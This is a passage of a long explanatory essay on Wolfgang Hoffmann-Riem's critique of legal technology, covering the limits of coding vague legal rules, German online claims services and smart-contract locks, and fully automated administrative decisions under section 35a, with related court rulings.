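# Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem on legal technology and the limits of automated legal decisions

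## Why Hoffmann-Riem thinks much of law cannot be turned into software

Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem (born 1940) is a German scholar of public law who writes about how digital technology affects legal systems. He held a chair at the University of Hamburg from 1974 to 2008 and has been an affiliate professor for law and innovation at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg since 2011. He also sat on the Federal Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2008, and was a member when it established a fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems.

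In 2021 the new *Journal of Cross-disciplinary Research in Computational Law* opened with an article by Hoffmann-Riem. COHUBICOL, the EU-funded research project that launched the journal, invited him because it wanted to signal its attention to legal practice. The journal publishes each article with a reply from an expert in another discipline and the author's answer to that reply. A counterpart to the article, *Legal Technology*, appeared in the Bucerius Law Journal. In 2022 he published a long German book, *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* (roughly, "Law Caught in the Pull of Digital Change"), which sets out the argument step by step.

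In the Bucerius article, Hoffmann-Riem expects digitalisation to change society about as much as the printing press and industrialisation did. But he doubts that software can do every part of legal work.

Legal technology, or legal tech, has no settled definition. Hoffmann-Riem uses the term for digital technologies that help to identify, interpret and apply the law, and sometimes to create it. These include a search in a legal database, a program that assembles a contract from text modules, and a system that issues an official decision by itself. Computational law is law in a form that software can process, so that the software can support or make a legal decision. Some writers prefer the term "computational law" to "legal tech", and others treat legal tech as an application of computational law. COHUBICOL distinguishes data-driven systems, such as predictive analytics, from code-driven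 systems, in which someone writes rules as instructions. Hoffmann-Riem begins his argument with code.

### Rules that someone has to complete

An algorithm follows predefined steps in a language that leaves the machine nothing to interpret, so anyone who turns a statute into code must write unambiguous instructions. Hoffmann-Riem grants in the book that some rules leave no room for interpretation, for instance because they use numbers or because everyone accepts a certain meaning of the words. Many other rules are general, and someone must first give them a definite meaning for the case at hand. German lawyers call this step concretisation (*Konkretisierung*), and he thinks programmers will find it difficult and often impossible to do in advance.

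Legal rules leave decisions open in several ways. A statute may use a vague term, such as "reliable". It may set a goal and leave the means open, or require an authority to forecast events or weigh competing interests, as the principle of proportionality does. Other rules call for a judgment that the decision-maker must personally answer for, such as whether someone acted negligently, what sentence fits a crime, or how likely an offender is to reoffend. Even the facts can depend on such a judgment, because German administrative judges decide whether a fact is true according to their own conviction. Rules also combine several vague terms and refer, often implicitly, to the rest of the legal order. Their content can change while the wording stays the same, because courts reinterpret them or because the circumstances the legislature had in mind have changed.

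Legal theorists writing in English would call much of this open texture, a phrase H. L. A. Hart made familiar for the way legal language leaves some cases unsettled until someone decides them. Hoffmann-Riem does not use the phrase in these chapters. He writes of rules that are open to interpretation and in need of concretisation, which also covers clauses that give an authority discretion. Such a clause may be clear, but the legislature has left the choice to someone else. "Reliable" has an open texture in Hart's sense, and a sharper definition could settle its meaning, at least for a while. But a programmer who replaces an authority's discretion with a fixed rule takes away a power that the legislature conferred on purpose.

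When people fill these gaps, they produce what Hoffmann-Riem calls a social construct, though he adds that this is not an arbitrary game with language. A judge or official works with precedents, commentaries and the arguments of those involved, inside an organisation with its own procedures, staff and budget, and often with a possible appeal in mind. Where the law has provided for that organisation and those procedures, he considers it legitimate for them to influence the result, along with the experience and intuition of the people who work there. The law marks out a corridor of defensible results, and the choice within it depends on these other considerations. Two officials could therefore decide the same case differently without either making a mistake.

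### What software fixes in advance

Hoffmann-Riem rejects the idea that software development is a neutral technical act, because developers set goals and make value judgments when they work out what a program must do. He observes that the institutions that use a program seldom write it themselves. They buy it from specialised firms or pay such firms to adapt a finished product, and the people who write software for legal use are not always lawyers.

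Once the program runs, it contains its makers' purposes, values and past experience, detached from the context in which they arose. Hoffmann-Riem calls such a program a sociotechnical construct because people make it in a social setting to operate technically. He also applies the term to systems that learn and reprogram themselves. A person can restore some context, for example by entering the particulars of a case, but the program again processes that input in a purely technical way.

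A human decision-maker can use tacit knowledge, intuition and empathy, and a panel of judges can deliberate and change one another's minds. Hoffmann-Riem writes that software agents cannot do this, "at least so far", and could at most simulate a deliberation. With that qualification, this is an empirical claim about the technology of 2021, and language models have since made it harder to defend. He adds in a footnote that even if computers learned to interpret meaning, their interpretation would differ in quality from one that people reach through social interaction. Better machines cannot refute this second claim, but he would need to explain why the social origin of an interpretation should matter when the result is the same, and he does not do so there.

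Hoffmann-Riem acknowledges that people sometimes decide on hidden criteria, including unlawful ones, and that software can keep those out. But a discriminatory criterion in the code takes effect in every case the program handles.

How serious all this is depends on how far the software decides. Hoffmann-Riem borrows a scale from the Data Ethics Commission, a body appointed by the German government, which proposed it in 2019:

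- In an *algorithm-based* decision, a person decides with the help of information that software has calculated. The person keeps the choice, though the convenience may tempt them to overlook whatever the software left out.
- In an *algorithm-driven* decision, a person still decides, but the software's output in practice narrows the choice. The risk is that nobody looks hard at the room that remains.
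- In an *algorithm-determined* decision, the software replaces the person.

He finds the scale helpful but very coarse. One difficulty is that the distinction between the first two types depends on the user's behaviour rather than on the software. For example, a hurried official may let a risk score steer the decision, when a sceptical one would treat the same score only as information.

### Three rules and the choices behind their code

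The three rules below make the argument easier to test. The first is invented. The other two build on Hoffmann-Riem's examples, but the programming choices are not his.

Suppose a statute grants an allowance to households with a monthly income below 2,000 euros. Comparing an income with that limit takes no judgment, and a computer will do it more reliably than a clerk. But the programmer has to know what counts as income, whose income belongs to the household, and whether an unusually good month is averaged with the others. The coding is routine if the statute or a regulation answers these questions, but otherwise the programmer has to answer them.

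Suppose that only a "reliable" person may receive a trading licence. The programmer must list the facts that count against an applicant, perhaps tax debts and convictions, and decide how far back to look, how heavily each fact weighs and what total disqualifies an applicant. An official faces similar questions, but only for the applicant at hand. The program can weigh only facts for which someone created a field, while the official can also respond to something nobody foresaw, such as an illness that explains the debts.

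The third rule comes from the law on public security. The graver the threatened harm, the lower the probability that the authorities must show before they may intervene. To code it, a programmer first has to place harms to life, liberty and property on one numerical scale, say from 1 to 10. Then comes a formula that gives the required probability for each grade of harm *h*. Here are two candidates:

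- Formula A: required probability = 0.5 / *h*
- Formula B: required probability = 0.55 − 0.05 × *h*

Under both formulas, the required probability falls as the harm grows, so both satisfy the legal rule. They also agree at the ends of the scale, requiring 50 per cent for the slightest harm and 5 per cent for the gravest, but they differ in between. For a harm of grade 5, formula A requires a probability of 10 per cent and formula B requires 30 per cent. If the actual probability is 20 per cent, the police may act under A but not under B. The legal rule requires only that the threshold fall as the harm grows, and infinitely many formulas meet that condition.

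The sliding rule can be coded as an explicit curve that applies to everyone in the same way. If the authority publishes the curve, anyone can criticise it, whereas an officer may leave their sense of proportion unspoken. But whoever codes the rule adds law that the legislature did not write, and adds it for all future cases at once.

### The knowledge that legal work uses

Hoffmann-Riem also explains this limit by asking what people need to know to apply law. He lists eleven kinds of knowledge, beginning with knowledge of statutes and precedents. Another is knowledge of the part of reality that a rule concerns, meaning the technical, economic or cultural conditions that shaped it. He treats these conditions as part of the rule, so a change in them can change what the rule requires even if its text stays the same. Contextual knowledge covers the circumstances of the individual case and its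 social and political setting. Procedural knowledge includes both official and informal ways of getting something done. Implementation knowledge concerns how likely people are to comply with a decision and what effect sanctions have.

A program can use such knowledge only if it is in digital form, or someone has translated it, and it is up to date. Where these conditions hold, Hoffmann-Riem sees a great advantage for software, which can search and evaluate far more material. He thinks they may hold for knowledge of the regulated part of reality, forecasts, knowledge of regulatory instruments and implementation knowledge. For the other kinds, he says there can be limits and each needs examination.

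This is less than the long list suggests. He offers no test for telling which knowledge will resist digitisation, and the kinds he considers promising are not the ones a layperson would guess, since forecasting compliance sounds harder than storing statutes. Informal procedure and the context of a single case seem most likely to resist it, because people often never write them down. But an authority may start recording them, so the kinds of knowledge that resist digitisation can change.

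### Writing the law for machines

If vague language is the obstacle, legislatures could write more precisely. *Recht Digital* (Mohabbat Kar, Thapa and colleagues, 2019), written for the Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a centre for public-sector computing at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, proposes law that machines can understand and authorities can automate. As Hoffmann-Riem describes the proposal, lawmakers would use standardised terms in a machine-compatible format from the outset and link them to digital sources of data, so that a statute would need no further interpretation before it became code.

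Hoffmann-Riem writes that the idea of turning law into software contradicts almost everything scholars have learned over recent centuries, or at least decades, about language, especially legal language, and about how well rules can deal with varied contexts and changing conditions. Specialists almost unanimously reject the view that law and its application can be standardised throughout. For detailed reasons, he refers readers to the legal scholar Margrit Seckelmann, whose critique of the proposal convinced him.

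The appeal to consensus is a modest argument that depends heavily on the word "throughout". Even if the law cannot be standardised throughout, how much of it a legislature could standardise remains open, and Hoffmann-Riem has already conceded that some rules are unambiguous. His argument about flexibility is better. Standardising a vague term takes away the courts' ability to use it to respond to situations the legislature did not imagine. Whether that loss is acceptable will differ between a housing allowance and a police power.

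The German government has since moved towards digitally suitable law without adopting a machine language for statutes. Spitz (2024) traces the federal "Digitalcheck" to the 2021 coalition agreement, which called for checking, before the legislative procedure begins, whether a law can be carried out digitally. Spitz defines digitally suitable laws as those that allow simple and effective implementation using digital means for everyone's benefit. This definition does not require removing interpretation. On the form in the Digitalcheck (2026), drafters state whether they have followed each of several principles, including one on digital communication and processing, and point to the relevant provisions. They may also answer "no" or "not relevant" and give a reason.

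Work on terminology goes further. A report for the IT-Planungsrat (2025), the council in which the federal and state governments coordinate their information technology, describes a common language as a central task for the whole administration. Its model would keep each data field in one place so that offices could reuse one another's data, and it recommends breaking legal terms down into components. This is close to the 2019 proposal, except that an authority can break "income" into components while the statute itself stays in ordinary German.

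The most ambitious current project is "Law as Code", an initiative of SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation. According to the IT-Planungsrat (2026), the goal is for the state to publish laws as both text and code. Authorities, companies and civil society groups could then use the code directly in their own systems, and one reference version would replace the many they now build separately. The argument for the project is that a "translation gap" exists between legal text and code. On this view, legal rules already contain models that are basically algorithms, though some are only implicit, and programmers lose time and content when they reconstruct these models from the text.

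Hoffmann-Riem argues that an open rule often has no finished model behind its words, so interpretation has to supply what is missing. The sliding rule fits this description. His position conflicts with the view that a statute contains a finished model and that interpretation loses some of it in recovering it, although that view does fit the income threshold.

Official code would still address one of his worries, which is that a software supplier's reading of a statute can currently be hidden inside a product. If a public body chose the reading and published it as code, people could see the choice and object to it. For "reliable" or the sliding rule, that body would have to choose the list of facts or the curve itself. Legislatures are free to do this, and they make the same trade of flexibility for certainty whenever they enact a speed limit. But they would first have to decide that they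 wanted a more rigid law, and the coding would follow from that political decision.

In *Computing the law*, a University of Graz interview, the legal theorist Burkhard Schafer takes a position between the two camps. He says people can always, and trivially, translate law into code, but every translation loses some of the original meaning and adds nuances of the translator's own. He adds that code counts as law only if people decide to treat it that way, which may be a good choice for one purpose and a very bad one for another. His view fits the three rules above better than any claim that law can or cannot be coded. It also turns Hoffmann-Riem's "often impossible" into a question of how much meaning is lost and who bears the consequences.

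### Hildebrandt's broader question

Mireille Hildebrandt, the lawyer and philosopher who initiated COHUBICOL, raises a more sweeping doubt about computational law. She opened a 2023 conference of the project with a position paper on its future. In *Introductory Address*, she asks whether a computational rule of law could exist at all, or whether the idea goes too far because the rule of law cannot be reduced to computation.

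In *A Philosophy of Technology for Computational Law* (2020), Hildebrandt argues that code-driven and data-driven law both assume that legal practice can be computed. She then asks what written text makes possible for law and connects core principles of the rule of law to those possibilities. She develops this connection in *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, arguing that the principles depend on what written legal acts allow people to do and that text-driven law offers its own kind of legal protection. When she discusses rules that exist as code, she puts the word "law" in quotation marks.

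Hoffmann-Riem sorts rules by how much they leave open, and he has little reason to object to automating a rule that leaves nothing open. Hildebrandt asks what happens to legal protection when law moves from text to code, a question that arises even for the clearest rule. A family can argue about what "income" means in a written income threshold, but if the code is the rule, the meaning is fixed in the program before the family can argue. Her question therefore applies to more rules than his. An objection based on it would also be harder to establish, since a state could keep the text authoritative and let families challenge any result the code produces.

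Hoffmann-Riem and Hildebrandt differ partly in how they use words. He counts law that software merely supports as computational law, while her doubts are about a rule of law that itself runs on computation. In her position paper, she starts from the premise that lawyers must come to terms with a rich variety of legal technologies, and she asks how these tools can enter legal practice while the rule of law itself remains non-computational.

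## Online claims services and contracts that enforce themselves

Hoffmann-Riem welcomes online services that help people obtain what the law already grants them, but he objects to contracts that software enforces by itself, for instance by locking tenants out of their flat when the rent is late.

### One claim from the online form to the court

Hoffmann-Riem gives three German services as examples of the use of legal technology he welcomes. Flightright checks whether passengers on a late flight can expect compensation. Tenants can use wenigermiete.de ("less rent") to check for free whether they pay too much compared with the local rent index. A third service, run by lawyers, checks welfare notices for free and challenges those that seem wrong. Some firms also look for customers themselves by matching passenger lists with data on delays.

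LG Landshut's *Wirksamkeit eines Online-Vertrages zur Abtretung von Fluggast-Ausgleichsansprüchen an einen EU-Rechtsdienstleister* (2026) describes one such claim, which came before this Bavarian regional court. A passenger flew from Singapore to Munich in February 2024 and arrived about 12 hours late. The passenger's claim was handled by a company based in Lithuania. Customers enter their flight details on its website, and the system checks them against a database. If the database confirms a relevant delay or cancellation, the customer adds personal details, signs on the screen and presses a button labelled "send application". This assigns the claim to the company, which keeps a commission if the claim succeeds. In this case the company sued the airline for 600 euros.

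The company lost in both courts for reasons unrelated to the flight. The local court in Erding dismissed the claim because the company was not on the German register of legal service providers. The Landshut court rejected that reason but held that the contract was invalid, so the company had no claim to enforce. Under German consumer law, a customer who orders online must expressly confirm a duty to pay, and the words "send application" do not mention payment. The airline had raised this point, so a consumer protection rule helped it avoid paying a company that a consumer had engaged. An invalid assignment leaves the claim with the passenger, who would have to start again. The Landshut court allowed a further appeal.

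The software could check the length of the delay because it is a matter of record. But even the rules on flights contain a term that needs interpretation, since an airline need not pay if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the disruption. In October 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this did not cover a strike that continued past its announced end, although the parent company had already reached an agreement (Betriebs-Berater, 2021). A programmer can add that ruling to the software, but someone will still have to decide the next unfamiliar case.

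Checking a rent takes more judgment. In areas with a housing shortage, a new rent may generally exceed the local comparative rent by at most 10 per cent. The housing association vhw describes a case from wenigermiete.de in which two tenants paid 726.60 euros a month for a Berlin flat of 60.55 square metres, or 12 euros per square metre. If the comparative rent were, for example, 9 euros per square metre, the limit would be 9.90 euros and the tenants would be paying about 127 euros a month too much. The calculation is simple, but the comparative rent depends on how someone rates the flat's location and fittings.

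### Claims that people would otherwise drop

Hoffmann-Riem values these services because many people never enforce such rights. For a delayed passenger, claiming compensation often takes more effort than the sum is worth. Someone who receives a faulty welfare notice may not know the law and, above all, may lack the money to contest the notice. By collecting and processing legal knowledge, the services help people enforce more of the rights they have. They can also offset unequal power, since an airline deals with such claims every day and a passenger perhaps once in a lifetime.

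The benefit is likely to be uneven. A company that earns only when it wins has a reason to accept clear cases and decline doubtful ones. Someone whose claim depends on a legal term open to interpretation may therefore be refused by the automated check and conclude that the law is against them. Hoffmann-Riem does not discuss this risk in his passage on the services. The risk does not defeat his argument, because that person can still go to a lawyer and is no worse off than before, unless the refusal discourages them.

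### Who may sell legal help

German law reserves much legal work for lawyers. The Legal Services Act applies to any activity in another person's concrete affairs that requires a legal assessment of the individual case, as the Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2019). LexFox, the company behind wenigermiete.de, used an exception for registered debt collectors. Tenants assigned their claims to LexFox, which pursued their landlords at no financial risk to the tenants.

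A lower court held that this went beyond debt collection. According to IWW's *Legal Tech als Inkassodienstleistung ist echte Rechtsdienstleistung*, it declared the assignment void and therefore dismissed LexFox's suit. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, disagreed on 27 November 2019 and found that the licence "still" covered the business model, in IWW's cautious wording. The decision is nearly a hundred pages long, according to *Paukenschlag aus Karlsruhe* ("Bombshell from Karlsruhe"), Remmertz's 2019 article for the Munich bar.

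In a later tenancy case, which vhw discusses in *Dauerbrenner Inkassodienstleister*, the appeal court took the Federal Court's rulings to mean that a licensed debt collector may pursue customers' claims but may not defend customers against claims by others. LexFox's model is therefore more useful to tenants who want money back than to those whose landlords are demanding more.

Another dispute concerned document generators, which assemble a contract from stored text modules based on the user's answers to questions. In June 2020 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne decided that this was not a legal service requiring a licence. Hoffmann-Riem links the decision to the fact that no human examines the individual case. The Federal Court of Justice also allowed the generator, a legal publisher's product called Smartlaw, on 9 September 2021 (Koster 2021). The publisher had promised an "individual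 contract" made in cooperation with a lawyer. According to the city's bar, the Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg, in *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021), the court still held that the algorithm guiding the customer did not act in anyone's concrete affairs.

This reasoning fits Hoffmann-Riem's point that a program's makers settle legal questions in advance, here by writing the text modules. But it has the odd consequence that a program can draft a consumer's contract without a licence and without taking into account the consumer's situation as a whole, although a person would need a licence to draft a contract for someone else.

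Parliament had by then reformed the law with an act that took effect in October 2021. The act partly lifted the ban on success fees for lawyers, put lawyers on an equal footing with debt collectors in out-of-court collection, and tightened the registration requirements for collection companies that use legal tech. An expert opinion for the consumer federation vzbv (2024) concluded that the reform and the Federal Court's rulings had brought a high degree of legal certainty, and that only marginal doubts remained about the scope of the collection licence, for example in competition law.

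The Landshut judgment has since shown a gap in this system. The court held that the Legal Services Act did not apply to the Lithuanian company because it worked from abroad and the passenger's claim arose under EU law, which is not "German law" under the Act. Otherwise, the court argued, passengers elsewhere in the EU could not hire a provider from their own country against a German airline unless that provider had registered in Germany. Other German courts, including the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in 2024, have taken the opposite view. If the Landshut reading prevails, two companies could offer the same passenger the same automated check, and only the one in Germany would have to register.

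The 2021 Smartlaw ruling does not settle whether a company needs a licence to offer legal advice through a chatbot. *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* points out that the ruling dealt specifically with a pre-programmed generator. A chatbot based on a language model composes a new answer to the facts that a user describes, which looks much more like assessing an individual case.

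Laypeople already use AI for legal writing. RAK Köln (2026), the Cologne bar, reports that complaint proceedings rose considerably in 2025 and that complainants increasingly use AI to write their letters. A layperson, such as a tenant who asks a chatbot about a rent increase, may have nobody to check the output. Lawyers who use AI, unlike laypeople, have a duty to check the output themselves and take responsibility for the final version, according to *Hinweise zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* by Remmertz (2026), a guide that the federal bar (BRAK) published in October. The Federal Court of Justice has also warned that an appeal brief with text copied from AI may be inadmissible, as BRAK reports in *BGH warnt Anwälte vor blinder Übernahme aus KI-Texten*.

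### Contracts that carry out their own sanctions

A smart contract is a digital agreement that carries out some of its terms automatically. Hoffmann-Riem gives the examples of a rented flat that locks itself when the tenant falls behind with the rent and a leased car that no longer starts after the driver misses an instalment.

Hoffmann-Riem's objection starts from how law usually works. A legal rule sets out what people may or must do, and they can decide whether to comply. If they do not, they risk damages, a fine or state enforcement, which normally follows a warning. He thinks this warning protects autonomy because it treats people as thinking beings who can act ethically and may have reasons to accept a sanction.

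Technical enforcement bypasses that decision by limiting what people *can* do. It works even if they don't know the rule. The same is true of filters that block hateful posts or copyrighted material before anyone sees them.

The person also cannot object to the rule or its application in their case before the sanction takes effect, and Hoffmann-Riem sees an imbalance of power in this. Suppose a tenant pays less because the heating has failed, which German law may allow. The software registers a missing payment and locks the door. The tenant may have owed nothing more, but cannot explain this until after being locked out.

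Finally, automatic enforcement leaves no room for justified rule-breaking. Sometimes breaking a rule serves its purpose better than obeying it, as when a driver crosses a line on the road to avoid a crash. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann called such conduct "useful illegality" (*brauchbare Illegalität*). A car designed to be unable to cross the line could not avoid the crash this way.

These points do not apply equally to every technology. A filter can prevent the breach, so it removes the ability to disobey. The payment lock on a leased car does not, since the driver can still fail to pay and only loses the use of the car afterwards. Useful illegality is therefore a better argument against filters than against payment locks, although a driver in arrears might need the car to take an injured person to hospital. The lack of any chance to object is the more important point against locks.

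### The reply that the parties agreed

Defenders of smart contracts can answer that nobody forced the customer to sign, and that a customer who thinks the lock was wrong can sue afterwards. The article *Smart Contracts* describes automatic performance as a possible "holy grail" of reliable transactions, because neither side can take advantage of the other by breaking its promise. It compares this to barter, in which both sides hand over their goods at the same time and need neither trust nor a court.

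Barter is a poor model for a lease, which runs for months or years. If the heating fails or the car turns out to be defective, the parties may disagree about what the customer owes. Consent is also weaker than the reply assumes. In the Landshut case, customers could sign the agreement without opening it, and they had to tick a box saying they had taken note of a price list, whether or not they had read it.

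The right to sue afterwards is least useful to the people Hoffmann-Riem has in mind when he praises the claims services. They often drop valid claims because going to court costs too much or because they do not know their rights. If they are locked out of the flat or the car, they have to start the lawsuit themselves while unable to use it.

The Federal Court of Justice relied on similar reasoning in a case about electric cars, summarised by the law firm Noerr in *New ruling on a clause regarding remote deactivation of an e-car battery*. Drivers had bought their cars but leased the batteries from a French bank, whose standard terms allowed it to block charging remotely if it terminated a lease for cause. A consumer association sued, and on 26 October 2022 the court held that the clause was invalid, at least towards consumers. The clause wrongly put the burden on customers to secure continued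 use of the battery, even when the lease was still valid. Customers who claimed a right to pay less would always risk having the bank terminate the lease and block charging. This would usually also disable the car, which belonged to the customer and was worth far more than the battery. The court noted that the bank could claim compensation or ask for a deposit instead.

The ruling supports Hoffmann-Riem, but it does not ban every lock. It concerned standard terms, and the argument about the customer's own property does not apply to his example, where the leasing company owns the car. His example is harsher in another way, because the car stops as soon as an instalment is overdue, whereas the bank in the court case had to terminate the lease first.

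An advance warning would answer part of his objection. In Kainer and Halkenhäuser's case study of the battery dispute, the lessor must announce the lock 14 days ahead. The customer can then pay or go to court, but still has to act first.

German law allows some sanctions before a court has heard the case. In its *Urteil vom 19. Dezember 2025*, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the owner of a private car park may have a car towed once its paid time has run out, usually without having to wait. A sanction is therefore not wrong merely because there was no prior hearing. But the car park owner is defending land against someone who no longer has a right to use it, whereas a tenant in arrears still possesses the flat. A landlord who locked it would be interfering with the tenant's possession.

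In its *Urteil vom 6. Mai 2026*, the court also upheld a clause that lets a supplier cut off a customer who breaks an agreement made to avert a cut-off, provided that the measure is proportionate. A program can detect a missed instalment, but an automatic cut-off would skip the proportionality assessment, which requires someone to weigh the consequences for the particular household.

Woebbeking reports in *The Impact of Smart Contracts on Traditional Concepts of Contract Law* that some writers expect smart contracts to fit into existing contract law, while others predict the beginning of its end. In the battery case, at least, ordinary contract law was enough to invalidate the clause, although the technology to carry it out existed.

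A claims service and a lock can use equally simple software, which may do little more than compare a date or a sum with a limit. An airline or landlord can contest an unfounded demand from a claims service before paying, but a lock can wrongly shut a tenant out before anyone has examined the case. Claims services also work for the weaker party, while the lock usually serves the stronger one.

These differences do not always coincide. An air ticket could enforce itself by automatically paying the passenger 600 euros after a long delay. The airline would be unable to plead extraordinary circumstances before paying, but it could easily do without the money while it sought repayment, whereas a tenant cannot do without a home. Hoffmann-Riem's objection, as he words it, covers both contracts, but it is much stronger where a later judgment cannot repair the harm.

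## Automated decisions by German public authorities

German authorities issued decisions by computer long before the term "legal tech" came into use. Hoffmann-Riem mentions pension notices and civil servants' pay statements, which go out without a clerk checking each one. He does not object to this practice, but he is concerned about cases where the recipient thinks the notice is wrong, and about authorities wanting to automate decisions that require judgment.

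An administrative act (*Verwaltungsakt*), an authority's binding decision in an individual case, normally takes effect even if it is unlawful. It becomes final unless the recipient challenges it in time, usually within a month. The citizen therefore has to act first, often knowing little about how the authority reached the decision.

### What section 35a allows

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has governed fully automated administrative acts since 1 January 2017. It came out of a reform of tax procedure, according to the administrative lawyers Ludwigs and Velling. As reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, the section lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is the freedom to choose the legal consequence, as when the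 police may break up a gathering but do not have to. A margin of assessment is the freedom to judge whether the facts meet a legal condition, as when examiners grade a school-leaving exam and courts check only for certain kinds of error.

Permission to automate a decision must come from a statute, a regulation or a by-law, not an internal guideline. Hoffmann-Riem infers that lawmakers themselves must decide whether they can take responsibility for automation in a given field. He attributes the exclusion of discretionary decisions to the judgment that machines cannot weigh interests properly, and adds that this may change. He concludes that, for now, only fully determined decisions qualify, which in practice means standardised mass procedures.

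The wording of section 35a rules out full automation where the legislature left a choice to the authority, but not every time a legal term needs interpretation. For example, German courts review in full whether a trader is "reliable", so the authority has no margin of assessment, even though the word is vague. A legislature could therefore permit a fully automated check of reliability without conflicting with section 35a, although the term is hard to code.

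Tax offices and social benefit authorities have rules of their own, in section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code and section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. Both allow a fully automated decision as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. Neither rule requires a further provision to permit automation, and neither expressly excludes discretion. The tax rule also lets software attach supplementary clauses to an assessment if a finance ministry has ordered this in general, so a ministry can make the choice once for a whole class of cases.

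### A tax assessment from the program to the court

Suppose an employee claims the commuting allowance for 2026, which is 38 cents per working day for each kilometre between home and work. The shortest route is 25 kilometres, but the employee drives 34 because the shorter one is always congested. Tax law accepts a longer route if it is "obviously more convenient" and the employee regularly uses it. Over 220 days, the deduction is 2,842.40 euros for the longer route and 2,090 euros for the shorter one.

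Hoffmann-Riem objects that section 35a sets no requirements for the software that makes automated decisions and does not settle which kinds of algorithm an authority may use. He sees a general gap in German law, which has no specific rules for developing or updating such programs. It is therefore also unclear whether an authority may use software that keeps learning. He thinks it probably may not, since nobody could ensure that the software's decisions were lawful and legitimate.

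The gap also raises a question of democracy. Under the German constitution, all state authority must derive from the people. Parliament passes the tax statute, a minister answers to parliament for the tax offices, and officials follow the minister's instructions. A developer at an outside firm is not part of this chain of accountability, but may have to decide how many minutes a route must save to be "obviously more convenient". In 2011 the Federal Fiscal Court declined to require a saving of 20 minutes in every case, so a program with that threshold would be stricter than the law. Since the developers may have no legal training, Hoffmann-Riem sees a risk of considerable deficits in legitimacy.

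This worry is sound, but it does not apply only to code. Ministries have long issued circulars that tell officials how to read a vague term, and those also fix a choice for thousands of cases. The important questions are whether an accountable official made the choice and whether outsiders can find it. A ministry could meet most of the objection by setting the threshold in a published specification. Practice falls short of that, at least according to the *Hessisches KI-Verwaltungsgesetz*, a bill in the Hessian parliament (Hessischer Landtag). Its explanatory text states that the police, the tax administration and researchers use AI without consistent democratic or civil society control.

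When the tax return arrives, a risk management system determines whether an official should look at it. The Fiscal Code requires a random sample of cases to be checked and lets officials select others. Under the general rule in administrative law, the authority must establish the facts itself. It may rely on facts that a machine has gathered, but it must consider facts supplied by citizens if they matter to the case and the automated procedure would miss them. Tax forms have a field for such information, and an entry there gives an official reason to handle the point. An official should therefore see the return if an employee describes the congestion in that field, but may not see it if the employee only enters "34".

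Hoffmann-Riem fears that even an official who does look at a case will tacitly presume that the machine got the facts right. He says only that this cannot be ruled out, and he offers no figures. The presumption would do the most harm in these cases, because the law sends them to an official on the assumption that the machine may have missed something.

An authority must normally give reasons for a written or electronic administrative act, but it may omit them from an automated one if the circumstances of the case do not call for them. The Fiscal Code has the same exception. The employee needs no explanation if the tax office accepts the 34 kilometres, but if it allows only 25, the employee has to know why before deciding whether to object. Reasons also let the authority check its own work, and they let courts and the public check the authority.

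Hoffmann-Riem thinks automated notices can in principle contain proper reasons, but he sees a high risk that authorities will assemble them from stock text that does not address the particular case. A sentence such as "the shortest road connection applies" would state the usual rule correctly but ignore what the employee wrote about the traffic. Human officials use stock sentences too, but an official who has read the file can at least notice when one does not fit.

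If the objection fails, the employee can go to court, since the constitution guarantees judicial protection against public authority. The court cannot just run the tax office's program again. German law does not allow automated judgments, and a court reviews an administrative act instead of issuing it afresh. Hoffmann-Riem expects that judges will sometimes have to examine the program in order to follow the authority's reasons. He lists several obstacles:

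- Authorities often do not disclose their algorithms to the court, and no law settles whether they must.
- Judges are seldom experts on algorithms and may not understand what they receive.
- The source code alone does not reveal how the program reached a particular decision.
- Citizens know even less, so they can rarely base a challenge on a software error. The Fiscal Code itself bars publication of details of the tax risk management system where this could endanger even and lawful taxation.
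- With learning systems, often not even the programmers can trace how the current version works.

These obstacles matter less in the commuting case, because the court can hear evidence about the traffic, apply the statute and work out the correct deduction without seeing the program. The same is true of any decision that the law fully determines, and Hoffmann-Riem thinks section 35a allows only such decisions. Secrecy does more harm when the complaint is about selection, for instance if the system keeps singling out one group's tax returns for checks.

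Opacity is most harmful where an authority has discretion. A court then examines only whether the authority stayed within its limits and used its discretion for the purpose of the law, and it relies on the authority's stated reasons to do this. If those reasons are stock text and the program is secret, the court has little to review. Hoffmann-Riem hoped for software that could explain its decisions in ordinary language, which was still under development when he wrote. A language model can now write such an explanation in seconds, but a plausible explanation does not prove that the stated reasons produced the result.

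### Safeguards for the system as a whole

Because lawsuits over single notices achieve so little, Hoffmann-Riem wants safeguards that apply to the whole system, preferably before it goes into use. The authority would assess a program's likely consequences in advance and monitor them afterwards. EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for some kinds of profiling, but only to protect personal data, so he would create a separate one for administrative decisions. An expert body, as independent as possible, would audit and certify the hardware and software. The system would log its actions in each case and preserve the record as evidence. Outside experts could test the algorithms for hidden discrimination, irrelevant criteria and missing factors. He also suggests experimental legislation, so that lawmakers can gather experience first.

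Hoffmann-Riem thinks such measures can probably replace the safeguards of human decision-making only to a limited extent. Learning systems are the hardest case, because a certificate covers only the version that was tested, and the program may have changed since.

An authority could avoid that difficulty by freezing each version and testing the next one before using it, so that the certificate still describes the program in use. Freezing does not make a complex model easier to understand, however, so testers would have to judge it by its results on many trial cases. Such tests can reveal a pattern of discrimination, but they are less useful to an applicant who wants to know why the authority refused a permit.

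Governments have come to favour experimental legislation, one of Hoffmann-Riem's proposals. Under the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (Bund und Länder 2025), a reform plan that the chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed on 4 December 2025, the states were to check from 2026 whether their new laws need an experimental clause. The federal government had been doing so since May 2025. The plan treats these clauses mainly as a way to promote innovation, whereas Hoffmann-Riem wanted experiments because the legal order was not yet ready to protect people from automated decisions.

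### Article 22 and the "blunt sword"

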